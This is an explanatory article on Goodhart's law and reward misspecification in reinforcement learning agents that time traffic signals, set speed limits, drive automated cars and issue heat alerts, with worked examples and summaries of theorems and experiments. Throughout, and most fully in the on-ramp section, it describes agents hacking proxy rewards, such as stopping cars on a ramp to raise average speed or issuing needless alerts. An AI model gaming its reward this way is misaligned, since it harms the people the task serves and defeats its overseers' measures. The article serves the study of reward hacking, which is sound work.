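# Goodhart's law and misspecified rewards in reinforcement learning agents that control roads, signals and public warnings

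## How agents control roads, signals and warnings, and what they are rewarded for

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent receives a number, called a reward, after each action, and over many attempts it changes its behaviour to get higher rewards. For about two decades, researchers have trained agents to time traffic lights. More recently, they have also trained them to set motorway speed limits, drive automated cars through traffic and decide when to issue heat warnings.

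In all of these tasks, people want short journeys, clean air and no injuries, but the agent is rewarded for a proxy, such as average speed or queue length. Goodhart's law, which began as an economist's remark about monetary policy, holds that a proxy tends to stop working once somebody uses it as a target. These systems are especially prone to this problem because training adjusts the agent thousands of times to increase its reward.

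### One traffic light

In *Evaluating the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning based Adaptive Traffic Signal Control*, Kwesiga, Guin and colleagues (2026) trained an agent to control the traffic signals at a single junction in SUMO, a widely used traffic simulator. The junction has ten lanes, and the model leaves out right turns. In each direction, the main street has two through lanes and a left-turn lane, while the cross street has one through lane and one left-turn lane.

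At each decision, the agent receives the number of vehicles in every lane and how long each of eight signal phases has been green, with zero for a phase that is red. A phase here is the green light for one movement, such as eastbound left turns. These eighteen numbers are all the agent is given about the junction, and none of them concerns pedestrians or where drivers are going.

The agent chooses which pair of phases turns green next, from the eight pairs that can safely run together. Software around the agent removes any choice that would cut short the minimum green time or skip the yellow and all-red intervals. The software enforces these safety rules separately from the reward, so the agent cannot break them to reduce delay.

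The agent receives a reward after each decision. Kwesiga and colleagues calculate it by adding up the delay of every vehicle approaching the junction, dividing by 300 seconds and making the result negative. A vehicle's delay is the time it has lost compared with driving on an empty road. If three cars have lost 30, 60 and 90 seconds, the reward is −(30 + 60 + 90)/300 = −0.6. An empty junction earns zero, the highest possible reward.

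One run of the task from start to end is an episode, in this case an hour of simulated traffic, and the reward added up over it is the episode score. Training works with a slightly different sum, in which later rewards count for less:

r₀ + 0.99 r₁ + 0.99² r₂ + 0.99³ r₃ + …

With a discount factor of 0.99, a reward that arrives a hundred decisions from now counts for about 37 per cent of its full value. Traffic arrives partly at random, so the same behaviour earns a different total reward each time, and the agent is trained to maximise the average total.

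The agent's policy is the rule it uses to pick an action in each situation. Here the policy is a neural network that turns the eighteen numbers into a probability for each of the eight pairs. Training adjusts those probabilities using a second network, the critic, which learns to predict how much reward will follow from each situation. Suppose the critic predicts −20 before an action and −18 after it, and the reward in between is −0.6. The difference between the outcome and the prediction is −0.6 + 0.99 × (−18) + 20 = 1.58. Because the action did better than predicted, the algorithm makes it more likely in similar situations. A negative difference makes the action less likely. The algorithm also limits how much a single update can change the policy, which keeps training stable.

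Nothing in this procedure is specific to traffic, so the same algorithm would work with any reward. Apart from the fixed safety rules, the designers specify what they want from the agent only through the formula for delay.

The policy trained on one pattern of demand stabilised within about 500 simulated hours, and a policy trained on three patterns took about 1,250. In simulation, on a pattern included in both policies' training, they cut average delay by 11 to 32 per cent, depending on the traffic movement, compared with a well-tuned conventional controller that reacts to vehicle detectors.

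### Why designers need a proxy

The true reward measures what the designers or the public want, and the proxy reward is the measurable quantity the agent trains on instead. For the junction above, the proxy is vehicle delay, while the true reward would also have to include pedestrians, exhaust, crashes, and drivers on the quiet side street. Kwesiga and colleagues tested the more broadly trained policy on a demand pattern absent from its training. Vehicles turning left from the cross street, at 60 an hour, waited slightly longer than under the conventional controller. They attribute this to the reward, which counts delay across the whole junction and so gives little weight to a movement with few cars. Whether this is a fault depends on what the town wants from its signal.

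Journey time is the simplest version of the true reward, but it is a poor reward to train on. *A Survey on Traffic Signal Control Methods* (Wei, Zheng and colleagues, 2019) gives three reasons. Journey time depends on things the signal doesn't control, such as the speed a car would travel on an open road. The controller usually doesn't know the car's destination. And journey time is known only when the trip is over, by which time several junctions have each acted several times and it is very hard to work out which of those actions affected the result.

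Rare outcomes are even harder to learn from. The United States has a little over one road death per 100 million miles of driving, so an agent that learned from deaths alone would go tens of millions of miles without feedback. *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (Gilbert, Dean and colleagues, 2022) compares learning from such "sparse" rewards to being a student whose only graded assignment is the final exam. The usual remedy is to reward something that happens more often. The paper adds that nobody has a perfect definition of good driving, so designers fall back on what they can measure, such as the absence of collisions.

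Simulators also limit what an agent can be rewarded for, because it can't train on a quantity that its simulator doesn't produce. Transport agencies weigh delay against emissions, safety and fairness, as *Sim2Signal* (Al Rafi, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) points out, but simulators expose only some of these quantities.

Agents are rewarded for what a detector or simulator can report soon after an action. For traffic signals, these measures include queue length, waiting time, change in delay, speed, number of stops and number of vehicles passing through the junction. Designers commonly combine several of them in a weighted sum. Wei and colleagues were concerned that, although all these quantities correlate with travel time, the policy with the best weighted sum is not guaranteed to produce the shortest journeys. Small changes in the weights can produce very different results, and in their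 2019 survey they found no principled way to choose them.

### Goodhart's law, misspecification and hacking

Charles Goodhart stated his law in 1975, when he was an adviser at the Bank of England. British economists had found what looked like a stable relation between the quantity of money, national income and interest rates. In the early 1970s the authorities relied on this relation to control the growth of money through interest rates, but it broke down, and the money supply grew much faster than the equations had predicted. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) quotes Goodhart's statement that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once policymakers put pressure on it for control. The better-known version, "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, who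 was writing in 1997 about the auditing of British universities.

Goodhart's own wording is more useful for engineers because it concerns a relation between two quantities and the conditions under which people observed it. Under ordinary signal timings, short queues and quick journeys go together. Training an agent to keep queues short will find any timing that does so, including timings no engineer has tried, and the relation may not hold for those.

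Some differences between a proxy and the true reward are harmless. For example, dividing every delay by 300 seconds rescales the agent's rewards without changing the ranking of policies. Reward misspecification is a difference that changes which behaviour is best. Reward hacking is behaviour that scores well on the proxy reward and badly on the true reward. A designer can look for misspecification in the formula before training, but hacking appears only in the agent's behaviour.

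A flawed reward formula does not always lead to hacking. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) trained agents on deliberately flawed rewards in several simulators, including one of automated cars among human drivers. In that simulator, the true reward fell when the penalty on lane changes was too small, but not when the penalty on acceleration was too small.

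Pan and colleagues sort flawed rewards into three kinds, and their road examples make the differences plain.

- Wrong weights ("misweighting"). The proxy contains everything the true reward contains, in the wrong proportions. A city wants short commutes and also gentle acceleration, which keeps carbon emissions down. If the reward barely penalises acceleration, the agent has little reason to avoid the extra emissions.
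- A wrong measure for the right concept ("ontological" misspecification). Congestion could mean long commutes or it could mean low average speed. The two sound interchangeable until an agent pulls them apart, as when a simulated car raised the average speed by stopping on an on-ramp and never joining the motorway.
- Too narrow an area or period ("scope"). Measuring speed on every street costs too much, so a city measures it only on its highways, and the agent improves the figure by pushing congestion on to local streets. The same thing can happen with time: a score that stops counting at the end of the rush hour ignores whatever queue is left standing.

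### Four kinds of control

Other tasks use the same scheme of observation, action and reward as the traffic light. In the simulations by Pan and colleagues, the agent controls automated cars by setting their acceleration. It observes the position and speed of each one and of the cars directly in front and behind. In *Real-World Deployment and Assessment of a Multi-Agent … Variable Speed Limit Control System* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), every speed-limit sign on a motorway has its own agent. Each agent receives the speed and density of traffic at two nearby sensors and the limit that the next sign down the road is about to show.

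Issuing heat alerts can be framed as the same kind of problem as controlling road traffic. In *Rule-Bottleneck Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the agent observes the heat index, temperature and humidity, the day of the week, the alerts already issued and how many remain in the season's budget. Each day it decides whether to issue an alert. Its reward reflects the reduction in heat-related hospital admissions. Although this reward is close to the actual goal, it has to be estimated statistically because nobody can observe how many people would have gone to hospital without the alert.

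| Task | What the agent does | Usual reward | Intended goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated cars in traffic | Sets each car's acceleration | Average speed, or commute time with penalties for harsh driving | Short journeys for everyone on the road, low emissions |
| Traffic signals | Picks the next green phase or its length | Weighted sum of queue, waiting time, delay and similar counts | Quick and safe travel, fairly shared |
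| Variable speed limits | Posts a limit from 30 to 70 mph on each sign | Credit for low limits in congestion, gradual slowdowns before it, and high limits on clear road | Fewer crashes, steady flow |
| Public alerts | Issues an alert or saves it for later | Estimated reduction in hospital admissions | Less illness and death from heat |

### What is in use in 2026

According to *Towards Real-World Deployment of Reinforcement Learning for Traffic Signal Control* (2021), no agent of this type had yet run a real traffic light. That is no longer true. *Traffic-R1* (Zou, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes a small language model that controls signals for more than 55,000 drivers a day. The model was first rewarded for matching the choices of human experts in 3,000 traffic scenarios. It then trained on a simulated grid of sixteen junctions, where the reward was based on average queue length and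 waiting time. Zou and colleagues report that average queues in the field were more than 5 per cent shorter. Because queue length was part of the training reward, this result shows that the proxy improved on real streets, but not whether the rest of the true reward did. They still described the system as in production when the work appeared at a conference in July 2026. However, they also call field deployment rare, and Kwesiga and colleagues wrote in March 2026 that several problems remain before such signals are ready for the street.

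Other live signals are labelled "AI" but work differently. Since August 2025, a controller at one junction in San Anselmo, California, has run quick traffic simulations up to ten times a second and selected the best of the permitted timings, according to the US Department of Transportation's *A Real-Time AI-Assisted Traffic Signal Control System in San Anselmo, California* (2026). In Shanghai, the police credit a model that learned from frontline officers and signal experts with a 12.9 per cent rise in average speed across 360 junctions, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *AI takes the wheel in Shanghai's traffic battle* (2026). *Beijing's autonomous intelligent signal light* (2026), a case study from the United Nations smart-city initiative U4SSC, describes AI-timed signals in Beijing's Tongzhou District without mentioning reinforcement learning. These systems are weaker evidence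 about reinforcement learning, but Goodhart's law still applies to them, since any method that searches for the timing with the highest average speed may find one that raises it while making some people worse off.

Variable speed limits have the clearest record of real use. The agents that Zhang and colleagues built began setting limits on a stretch of Interstate 24 near Nashville in March 2024 and were still doing so a year later. Automated cars that smooth the traffic around them have been on real roads only in trials, the largest of which put 100 cars on the same interstate in November 2022. The evidence on how such cars hack a reward comes from simulation. Human forecasters still decide when to issue heat alerts, and the agents that might one day do so are research models.

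## Why a good proxy fails when it is optimised

A proxy that tracks the goal under ordinary signal timings may stop doing so under the unusual ones that training finds.

### Four mechanisms

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) sorts the failures that Goodhart's law covers into four mechanisms: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. Several can occur at once. The road and warning examples here are hypothetical.

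Regressional Goodhart comes from noise. Suppose an engineer tries 1,000 signal timing plans in a simulator, for one simulated hour each, and keeps the plan with the largest measured saving in delay. Each measurement is the plan's true saving plus an error that depends on which cars happened to turn up:

measured saving = true saving + error

Suppose the true savings and the measurement errors both follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of two seconds. The plan with the best measurement out of 1,000 will then typically appear to save about nine seconds more than average. It is still a good plan, but the engineer should expect a true saving of only about four and a half seconds, because half of the measured saving is measurement error.

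Manheim and Garrabrant consider this the most basic mechanism, because every inexact measure has some error and picking the highest score favours plans that the error makes look better than they are. It is also the easiest to correct. *Embedded Agency* (2019) recommends Bayesian statistics, which here means lowering the winning plan's score according to how noisy the measurements are. The engineer could also run the best few plans again with fresh traffic.

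Noise is more dangerous when very large errors are fairly common. If a fault in the simulator occasionally deletes waiting cars, the plan with the best score may be the one that triggers the fault most often. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that the effect of optimising a measure depends on how the gap between the measure and the goal is distributed, especially on its extreme values. Under what they call the weak law, raising the measure further does nothing for the goal, while under the strong law it does harm.

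Extremal Goodhart occurs when optimisation moves a system out of the range in which people observed the proxy. Delay at a junction rises slowly with traffic while there is capacity to spare, and steeply once the junction is nearly full. Suppose a planner fits a straight line to data from quiet hours and trains a route-guidance agent on it. The line predicts that one more car always adds very little delay, so the agent will keep sending cars to the junction long after traffic has become too heavy for the line to be accurate.

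Measuring instruments can also fail at the extremes. Manheim and Garrabrant describe a wind gauge that reads too low once the wind exceeds its design limit. Its readings might predict damage well in moderate winds, but an agent with only a few warnings to issue each year would save them for the highest readings, where the gauge is wrong. *Embedded Agency* compares this to the difference between interpolating and extrapolating, and says extremal failures are harder to anticipate than regressional ones because behaviour changes sharply.

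Causal Goodhart occurs when acting on a system changes the relationship that made the proxy useful. A side street is fast because few drivers use it. If a navigation service sends everyone down that street, it stops being fast, even though the service's data were correct.

A proxy can also fail when it and the goal share a cause. Suppose cities that issue more heat alerts have fewer deaths on hot days because well-funded health departments both issue more alerts and open cooled public buildings. An agent rewarded for issuing alerts would issue more of them without opening any buildings, and might not prevent any deaths.

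In adversarial Goodhart, a useful measure fails because other people influence it to serve their own goals. Suppose a city's signals turn green early for buses that are running late. A bus company could get all its buses priority at every junction by printing a timetable they can't keep. Manheim and Garrabrant also class the "cobra effect" as adversarial Goodhart. In that story, which may not be true, British officials in colonial India paid for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect the money.

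These categories help people recognise a failure, but *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) observes that they fall short of a full mathematical account. A designer cannot use them to determine whether a particular proxy is safe.

### Why no simplified proxy is completely safe

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) proves that, under broad conditions, no proxy can be simpler than the true reward and still never mislead.

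Their definition compares two policies at a time. Write J_proxy(π) for the average total that a policy π earns under the proxy reward, and J_true(π) for the average total it earns under the true reward. The proxy is hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, for which

J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′).

A proxy is hackable if an agent can switch from policy π to policy π′ and raise its proxy score while lowering the true reward. If no such pair of policies exists, the proxy is unhackable.

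According to the theorem, a proxy that can never be hacked must be either trivial or equivalent to the true reward. A trivial proxy gives every policy the same total reward, so an agent cannot improve its score. An equivalent proxy ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does, as when a designer divides all delays by 300 seconds.

Skalse and colleagues illustrate the problem with a household robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Its owner values each clean room at 1. Suppose the proxy gives 1 for the attic, 1 for the bedroom and nothing for the kitchen. This proxy is unhackable as long as the robot either cleans a room or leaves it alone. If one plan scores higher than another, it cleans at least one more of the rewarded rooms and at worst leaves the kitchen uncleaned, so the owner is never worse off.

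The guarantee no longer holds if the robot can act at random. Suppose it cleans the attic with a probability of one half and does nothing else. On average, it scores 0.5 on the proxy and its work is worth 0.5 to the owner. If it cleaned only the kitchen, it would score 0, but its work would be worth 1. The plan that is worse for the owner therefore scores higher on the proxy. Agents usually do assign probabilities to their actions during training, as the traffic-light agent did for each pair of green phases.

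The general proof relies on the total reward being a weighted sum of how often the policy takes each action in each situation. This means that if each policy is a point on a map, the lines joining policies with equal proxy reward are straight and parallel, and so are the lines of equal true reward. Unless both sets of lines run the same way, they cross, and from any crossing there is a direction that raises the proxy reward and lowers the true reward. If all the neighbouring policies are available to the agent, some of them lie in that direction.

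The theorem assumes a finite number of situations and actions, and a reward that depends only on the current situation and action. The set of available policies must also contain some region within which the agent can change its action probabilities slightly in any direction. This condition holds for the set of all policies with fixed action probabilities, the set of policies that score within some small distance of the best possible score, and the set of policies that act almost predictably. Restricting an agent to good or nearly predictable policies therefore does not make an imperfect proxy safe.

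Restricting the agent to a finite list of policies helps. If a signal controller can only choose one of ten fixed timing plans, with no mixing between them, there is always a proxy that cannot be hacked and is neither trivial nor equivalent to the true reward. However, the proof constructs this proxy by adjusting the true reward until two of the policies score equally, so a designer who cannot write down the true reward cannot use this method.

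Skalse and colleagues concede that their definition of an unhackable proxy is arguably too strict. A proxy fails it if it ranks even one pair of policies in the wrong order, however small the difference between them and however unlikely the agent is to find them. A hackable proxy is therefore far from certain to be hacked. Whether training leads to hacking depends on the path it takes through the possible policies.

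### The turn at the boundary

Karwowski and colleagues explain that path geometrically. They describe each policy by its occupancy measure, which records how often the policy takes each action in each situation, with later visits discounted:

η(s, a) = the sum over t = 0, 1, 2, … of γᵗ × P(the agent is in situation s and takes action a at decision t)

Here γ is the discount factor. When it is 0.99, all the entries together add up to 100. If a signal agent always gives the side street one green phase in ten, the entries for that action add up to 10. A policy's total reward is then easy to calculate. One multiplies each entry by the reward for that situation and action, and adds up the results:

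J(π) = the sum over all s and a of η(s, a) × R(s, a)

Each policy can be plotted as a point in space whose coordinates are how often it takes each action in each situation. These points fill a polytope, a solid with flat sides. The corners are policies that never act at random, and all other policies lie between them. The solid has sides because no frequency can fall below zero. A policy on one of these sides never takes at least one of the actions available in some situation.

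In this picture, a reward is a direction, and improving a policy means moving as far as possible in that direction. The angle between the proxy and the true reward measures how much they disagree. Karwowski and colleagues measure it within the space that the polytope occupies, because differences in other directions don't affect any policy. If the angle is zero, the two rewards rank all policies identically. If it is below 90 degrees, a step straight along the proxy also increases the true reward.

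A triangle with corners (0, 0), (2, 2) and (3, −3) is enough to show what goes wrong. Each point in the triangle is a possible policy. The proxy reward is x and the true reward is x + y, so the angle between them is 45 degrees.

| Policy | Proxy reward (x) | True reward (x + y) |
|---|---|---|
| Start of training, (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| Where the path meets the wall, (2.4, 0) | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| End of training, (3, −3) | 3 | 0 |
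| Best policy for the true reward, (2, 2) | 2 | 4 |

The optimiser starts at (0, 0) and moves along the x-axis, because that is the quickest way to increase x. Both rewards rise together until it reaches (2.4, 0), where it hits the wall that runs from (2, 2) to (3, −3). It can still increase x by sliding down the wall, but y falls by 5 for every 1 that x gains, so each extra point of proxy reward reduces the true reward by 4 points. The optimiser ends at (3, −3) without ever coming near the best policy. Sliding down the wall adds 0.6 to the proxy reward and removes all 2.4 points of true reward that the optimiser had gained.

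Judged only by the first part of this training run, the proxy would look excellent. At a real junction, the agent might start by removing green time that no car is using, which helps everybody. Once no unused green time is left, it can reduce total delay only by taking time from one group of road users and giving it to another. Whether that is an improvement depends on things the proxy may leave out.

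Meeting a wall lowers the true reward only in some cases. According to Karwowski and colleagues, the angle between the proxy and the true reward must be larger than the angle between the proxy and a line perpendicular to the wall. In the triangle, these angles are 45 and about 11 degrees, so a fall is possible. Whether it happens also depends on which side of the proxy the true reward lies. If the true reward were x − y, it would also be 45 degrees from the proxy, but sliding down the wall would increase it from 2.4 to 6.

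In a real problem with many dimensions, the optimiser meets one constraint after another. Karwowski and colleagues prove that if the optimiser always follows the steepest path, the proxy reward gained per unit of distance never increases. Each new constraint turns the path further from the direction that raises the proxy fastest, which makes it easier for the true reward to start falling. More training therefore brings more risk. Practical training algorithms follow the steepest path only roughly, so this account is approximate for them.

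To find out how common the pattern is, Karwowski and colleagues generated small artificial environments, including grids of up to 14 by 14 squares, grids with a cliff along one edge, branching trees and random networks of up to 512 situations. In each environment, they drew two rewards at random, treated one as the true reward and made ten proxies by blending it with the other in varying proportions. They then optimised each proxy with gradually increasing pressure, for example by weakening a bonus for random behaviour.

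The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3 per cent of 30,400 cases. The drop was less severe for agents that discount future rewards heavily. The percentage depends on how the researchers sampled the rewards and includes even very small drops, so it is a poor guide to how often a carefully chosen traffic proxy would fail. Still, the pattern is common even when nobody constructs a proxy to produce it.

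### Stopping before the turn

If the true reward rises before it falls, a designer could try to stop training near the top. The difficulty is that the designer cannot see the true reward. Karwowski and colleagues get round this with a rule that uses only the proxy and an upper limit, θ, on the angle between the proxy and the true reward. Training should stop as soon as the next step satisfies

(gain in proxy reward) ÷ (distance moved) < sin θ × (length of the proxy reward vector).

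The length of a step is the distance between the occupancy measures before and after it. When a step gains little proxy reward for its length, it moves mostly at right angles to the proxy reward, and some possible true reward within the angle θ of the proxy would fall.

In the triangle, the proxy vector has a length of 1. The first leg of the path gains 2.4 over a distance of 2.4, a ratio of 1. The second leg, down the wall, gains 0.6 over a distance of about 3.06, a ratio of 0.196. If the designer knows that the angle is at most 45 degrees, the threshold is 0.71. The second ratio is below this, so training stops at (2.4, 0), just before the true reward falls. If the designer wrongly believes that the angle is at most 10 degrees, the threshold is 0.17, so training continues down the wall and the rule does not prevent the loss of true reward.

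Overestimating the angle is safer, because the rule still prevents a fall in the true reward, although it may stop training sooner than necessary. The designer must therefore know in advance roughly how bad the proxy could be. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating this from expert judgement or some other resource-intensive way of evaluating the true reward. That may be hard for a city that adopted a proxy because it could not measure what it wanted. The rule also needs the occupancy measure, which takes a lot of computation to estimate in a large environment.

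The rule gives up reward because it is designed to protect against every true reward within the angle. If the true reward in the triangle were x − y, stopping at (2.4, 0) would lose 3.6 points with no benefit. But a designer who knows only that the angle is at most 45 degrees cannot tell x − y from x + y. In the worst case, a policy at (x, y) earns an amount proportional to x − |y|, and no point in the triangle gives a higher value than (2.4, 0). Karwowski and colleagues also give a training objective for finding the policy with the best worst case directly, without following a particular path.

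In experiments by Karwowski and colleagues, early stopping prevented the drop in every case when they supplied the correct angle. The average loss of true reward from stopping early was about 10 per cent in the random networks, 20 per cent in the trees, 30 per cent on the plain grids, and more than 40 per cent both on grids with a cliff and on grids with a single free path to the goal. Half of the cases in the random networks lost almost nothing, but some cases in every type of environment lost almost everything. The researchers recommend the method mainly when avoiding a drop is essential.

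### Measuring hacking against a base policy

The usual definition of reward hacking doesn't specify how badly a policy must do on the true reward, or what counts as a proxy. An agent trained on the exact opposite of the true reward would do harm, but this wouldn't count as hacking a reasonable measure. Requiring a proxy to be unhackable would rule out almost every proxy that people use. Another approach requires the proxy to stay within a fixed distance of the true reward everywhere, but real proxies can be wrong by enormous amounts in unusual situations.

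In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) answer both questions using a base policy, a known way of behaving such as ordinary human driving. They start from how designers choose proxies. A designer who picks average speed as a measure of traffic flow is imagining normal drivers, among whom high speeds and short journey times go together.

Their definition has two parts. A proxy is reasonable if it has a positive correlation, r, with the true reward over the situations and actions that occur under the base policy, each weighted by how often it occurs. Reward hacking happens when a policy optimised for such a proxy earns less true reward than the base policy does:

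J_true(optimised policy) < J_true(base policy)

An invented example shows how both conditions can hold at once. One day in five is hot, and human forecasters always issue an alert on hot days. They also issue a needless alert on one mild day in eight. The proxy is how many thousands of people open an alert. The true reward is 5 for a useful alert and −1 for a needless one, which annoys people and costs money.

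| Day and decision | Share of days, human forecasters | Share of days, trained agent | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild, no alert | 70% | 0% | 0 | 0 |
| Mild, alert | 10% | 80% | 10 | −1 |
| Hot, alert | 20% | 20% | 10 | 5 |
| Daily average, human forecasters | | | 3 | 0.9 |
| Daily average, trained agent | | | 10 | 0.2 |

When the human forecasters decide when to issue alerts, the correlation between the two rewards is about 0.66, so the proxy is reasonable. The best policy for the proxy is to issue an alert every day. This more than triples the proxy reward but cuts the true reward from 0.9 to 0.2. The agent has hacked the reward by issuing alerts, as the forecasters did, but much more often. The correlation also disappears, because the proxy now has the same value every day.

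Laidlaw and colleagues checked their definition in five simulated settings, including pandemic lockdown policy, insulin dosing for patients with diabetes, and traffic control, where automated cars raised average speed by blocking an on-ramp. In all five, the proxy correlated with the true reward under a natural base policy, but training on the proxy alone brought the true reward below the base policy's level. From the definition, they also derived a lower bound on the true reward and a training method that keeps an agent close to the base policy.

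This approach has three advantages over the earlier ones. It excludes a proxy that is the opposite of the true reward, because their correlation would be −1. It accepts ordinary proxies even if they are badly wrong in rare situations. It also gives a city a practical standard for failure, which is whether the new agent does worse than the old signals.

Whether an agent counts as hacking under this definition depends partly on the base policy. Suppose the city in the example had decided whether to issue each day's alert by tossing a coin instead of employing forecasters, and that a hot day without an alert has a true reward of −5. The coin tosses would earn an average true reward of −0.4, and the proxy would still count as reasonable, with a correlation of about 0.26. But the agent that issues an alert every day would earn 0.2, more than the base policy, so it would not be hacking, even though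 it behaves the same way in both cases.

The two measures also differ in the triangle example. If the base policy is the starting point, (0, 0), the optimiser ends with a true reward of 0, which is no lower than where it began. Karwowski and colleagues would record a large drop from the peak of 2.4, but Laidlaw and colleagues would record no hacking. The drop matters to a city that cares about the improvement it could have had, while a city that only needs to avoid making things worse can use the base policy as its standard.

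The base policy also determines which situations the correlation covers. The forecasters in the example always issue an alert on a hot day, so the correlation would be 0.66 whether the penalty for failing to do so was 5 points or 5,000. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) makes the general point that the correlation places no limit on how bad the true reward can be in situations the base policy never reaches. A cautious base policy reaches few dangerous situations, so it provides little evidence about them.

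Liu and colleagues add that designers are often unsure of the correlation because they build proxies from rules of thumb or from limited and noisy data. Calculating it requires measuring the true reward, at least while the base policy is running. A city could do this for journey times by following a sample of trips, but for deaths on the road or in a heatwave, it might need years of records to estimate the correlation reliably.

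## Automated cars that raise average speed by blocking an on-ramp

Before 2022, researchers had collected many examples of reward hacking, often from games and small grid worlds, but had not systematically studied when it happens. Pan and colleagues did so with nine flawed proxy rewards in four simulations: road traffic, pandemic restrictions, insulin dosing and an Atari game. They trained agents on each proxy and then scored them on the true reward, which was not used in training. Training on five of the nine proxies made the true reward fall, and three of those five were traffic rewards.

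The best known of the three is the average-speed reward that led an agent to stop a car on an on-ramp. Laidlaw et al. and Liu et al. have since tested their own ideas on the same simulated task, so much of the evidence about reward hacking on roads comes from one junction.

### The simulated road

In the simulation, SUMO moves the cars and Flow connects SUMO to a reinforcement learning algorithm. Wu, Kreidieh and colleagues write in *Flow* (2017) that they wanted to study the long transition in which automated cars share the road with human drivers. A field test on a circular track had encouraged them, because adding one automated car to smooth out stop-and-go waves had cut fuel use by 40 per cent. In their own simulations, automating 5 to 10 per cent of the cars raised average speed by at least 40 per cent.

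The agent sets each automated car's acceleration from the positions and speeds of that car and its two neighbours. These six inputs do not include how long anyone has been waiting.

The simulated human drivers follow the Intelligent Driver Model, a standard formula for a car's acceleration at each moment:

acceleration = a × [1 − (v/v₀)⁴ − (s*/s)²]

Here, a is the car's maximum acceleration, v is its current speed and v₀ is the speed the driver wants. The gap to the car in front is s, and s* is the gap the driver wants, which grows with speed. On an empty road the last term is close to zero, so the car speeds up until it reaches v₀. When the gap shrinks below s*, the bracket becomes negative and the car brakes.

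Pan and colleagues use two road layouts. In the merge, an on-ramp joins a straight stretch of motorway. In the bottleneck, four lanes narrow to two and then to one, and the agent controls between one and four cars among 10 to 20 human drivers. *Optimizing Mixed Autonomy Traffic Flow With Decentralized Autonomous Vehicles and Multi-Agent RL* (Vinitsky, Lichtle and colleagues, 2020) describes a layout of this shape as a scaled model of the San Francisco–Oakland Bay Bridge. In simulation, the paper's agents increased the number of cars getting through by 20 per cent when one car in twenty was automated.

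The true reward on the merge favours short commutes, gentle acceleration and safe gaps between cars. The flawed proxy differs only in its first term, which measures average speed instead of commute time. According to Liu and colleagues, both rewards give a weight of 1 to the first term, 1 to acceleration and 0.1 to gaps.

### Why the car stops

Agents with small neural networks brought the ramp car on to the motorway, which slowed the other traffic slightly. Agents with larger networks stopped the car on the ramp and left it there. Most of the cars were already on the motorway, and they could drive faster when nobody merged in front of them.

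A hypothetical example shows the arithmetic. Suppose there are 20 cars on the motorway and 2 on the ramp, all travelling at 20 metres per second, so the average speed is 20. If the agent stops both ramp cars, the motorway drivers no longer have to brake for them and speed up to 25. The average becomes

(20 × 25 + 2 × 0) / 22 = 22.7 metres per second.

The reward has gone up by about 14 per cent, although two people are no longer going anywhere.

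Whether stopping the ramp cars raises the average speed depends on how many cars are on each road. With H cars on the motorway and M on the ramp, all moving at speed v, the average rises if the motorway cars gain more than (M/H) × v. In the example, they need to gain only 2 metres per second. If the ramp were as busy as the motorway, the motorway cars would have to more than double their speed, and the agent would do better to let everyone merge.

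Blocking the ramp can increase total commute time even though it raises average speed. Suppose each trip is one kilometre long. With the ramp open, all 22 cars travel at 20 metres per second, so each trip takes 50 seconds and the total is 1,100 seconds. With the ramp blocked, the 20 motorway trips take 40 seconds each, or 800 seconds. Blocking the ramp therefore saves time overall only if the two ramp cars' trips take less than 150 seconds each. Once those cars have spent ten minutes on the ramp, the total for all 22 cars is 2,000 seconds and still rising. Average speed stays at 22.7 metres per second throughout, provided new arrivals keep the motorway equally busy.

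Average speed and commute time diverge because a car's speed cannot fall below zero, while its commute time has no upper limit. Once a car has stopped, keeping it there does not lower the agent's reward any further. Rewarding speed instead of commute time therefore limits how much the harm to any one driver can affect the reward.

### Four traffic rewards

Pan and colleagues trained agents of many sizes on each of four flawed traffic rewards, three in the merge scenario and one in the bottleneck scenario.

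| Flaw in the proxy reward | Kind of flaw | Did the true reward fall? | Did behaviour change suddenly as networks grew? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty on acceleration too small | Wrong weights | No | No |
| Penalty on lane changes too small | Wrong weights | Yes | Yes |
| Average speed in place of commute time | Wrong measure | Yes | Yes |
| Speed monitored only near the merge | Too narrow an area | Yes | Yes |

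The acceleration penalty is the exception, plausibly because smooth driving also shortens commutes in heavy traffic, so an agent with a strong incentive to keep commutes short gains little from driving harshly.

Across the four simulations, only one of the four proxies with wrong weights made the true reward fall, compared with three of the four that used the wrong measure and the single one with too narrow a scope. Nine cases are too few to establish a rule, but they suggest that designers should worry more about what a reward measures than about its exact weights.

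### Larger networks and finer control

Pan and colleagues varied the agents' ability by changing the width and depth of their neural networks. Depending on the simulation, the largest network had between 100 and 10,000 times as many parameters (the values that training adjusts) as the smallest. Larger networks tended to earn a higher proxy reward but a lower true reward.

On the on-ramp task, agents merged until their networks passed a certain size. Larger ones stopped instead, which made the proxy reward jump and the true reward drop sharply. Pan and colleagues call such a sudden change a phase transition, by analogy with water freezing. An engineer who had tested only small networks and extended the trend would have expected larger ones to keep merging.

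A likely reason for the jump is that merging slowly gains the agent little. A car that creeps along the ramp and then merges still makes motorway drivers brake, and its own low speed reduces the average. The agent gets the full benefit only by switching to a different strategy, in which the car never merges.

The small network that Pan and colleagues used as their example of acceptable behaviour with the average-speed reward had only a single hidden layer of four units. Of the 23 clearly good or bad agents for this reward, one of the researchers classed seven as problematic by comparing their true rewards. The sample is large enough to show that both behaviours occur, but not to determine the network size at which one replaces the other. Pan and colleagues also acknowledge that a larger network does not always make a more capable agent.

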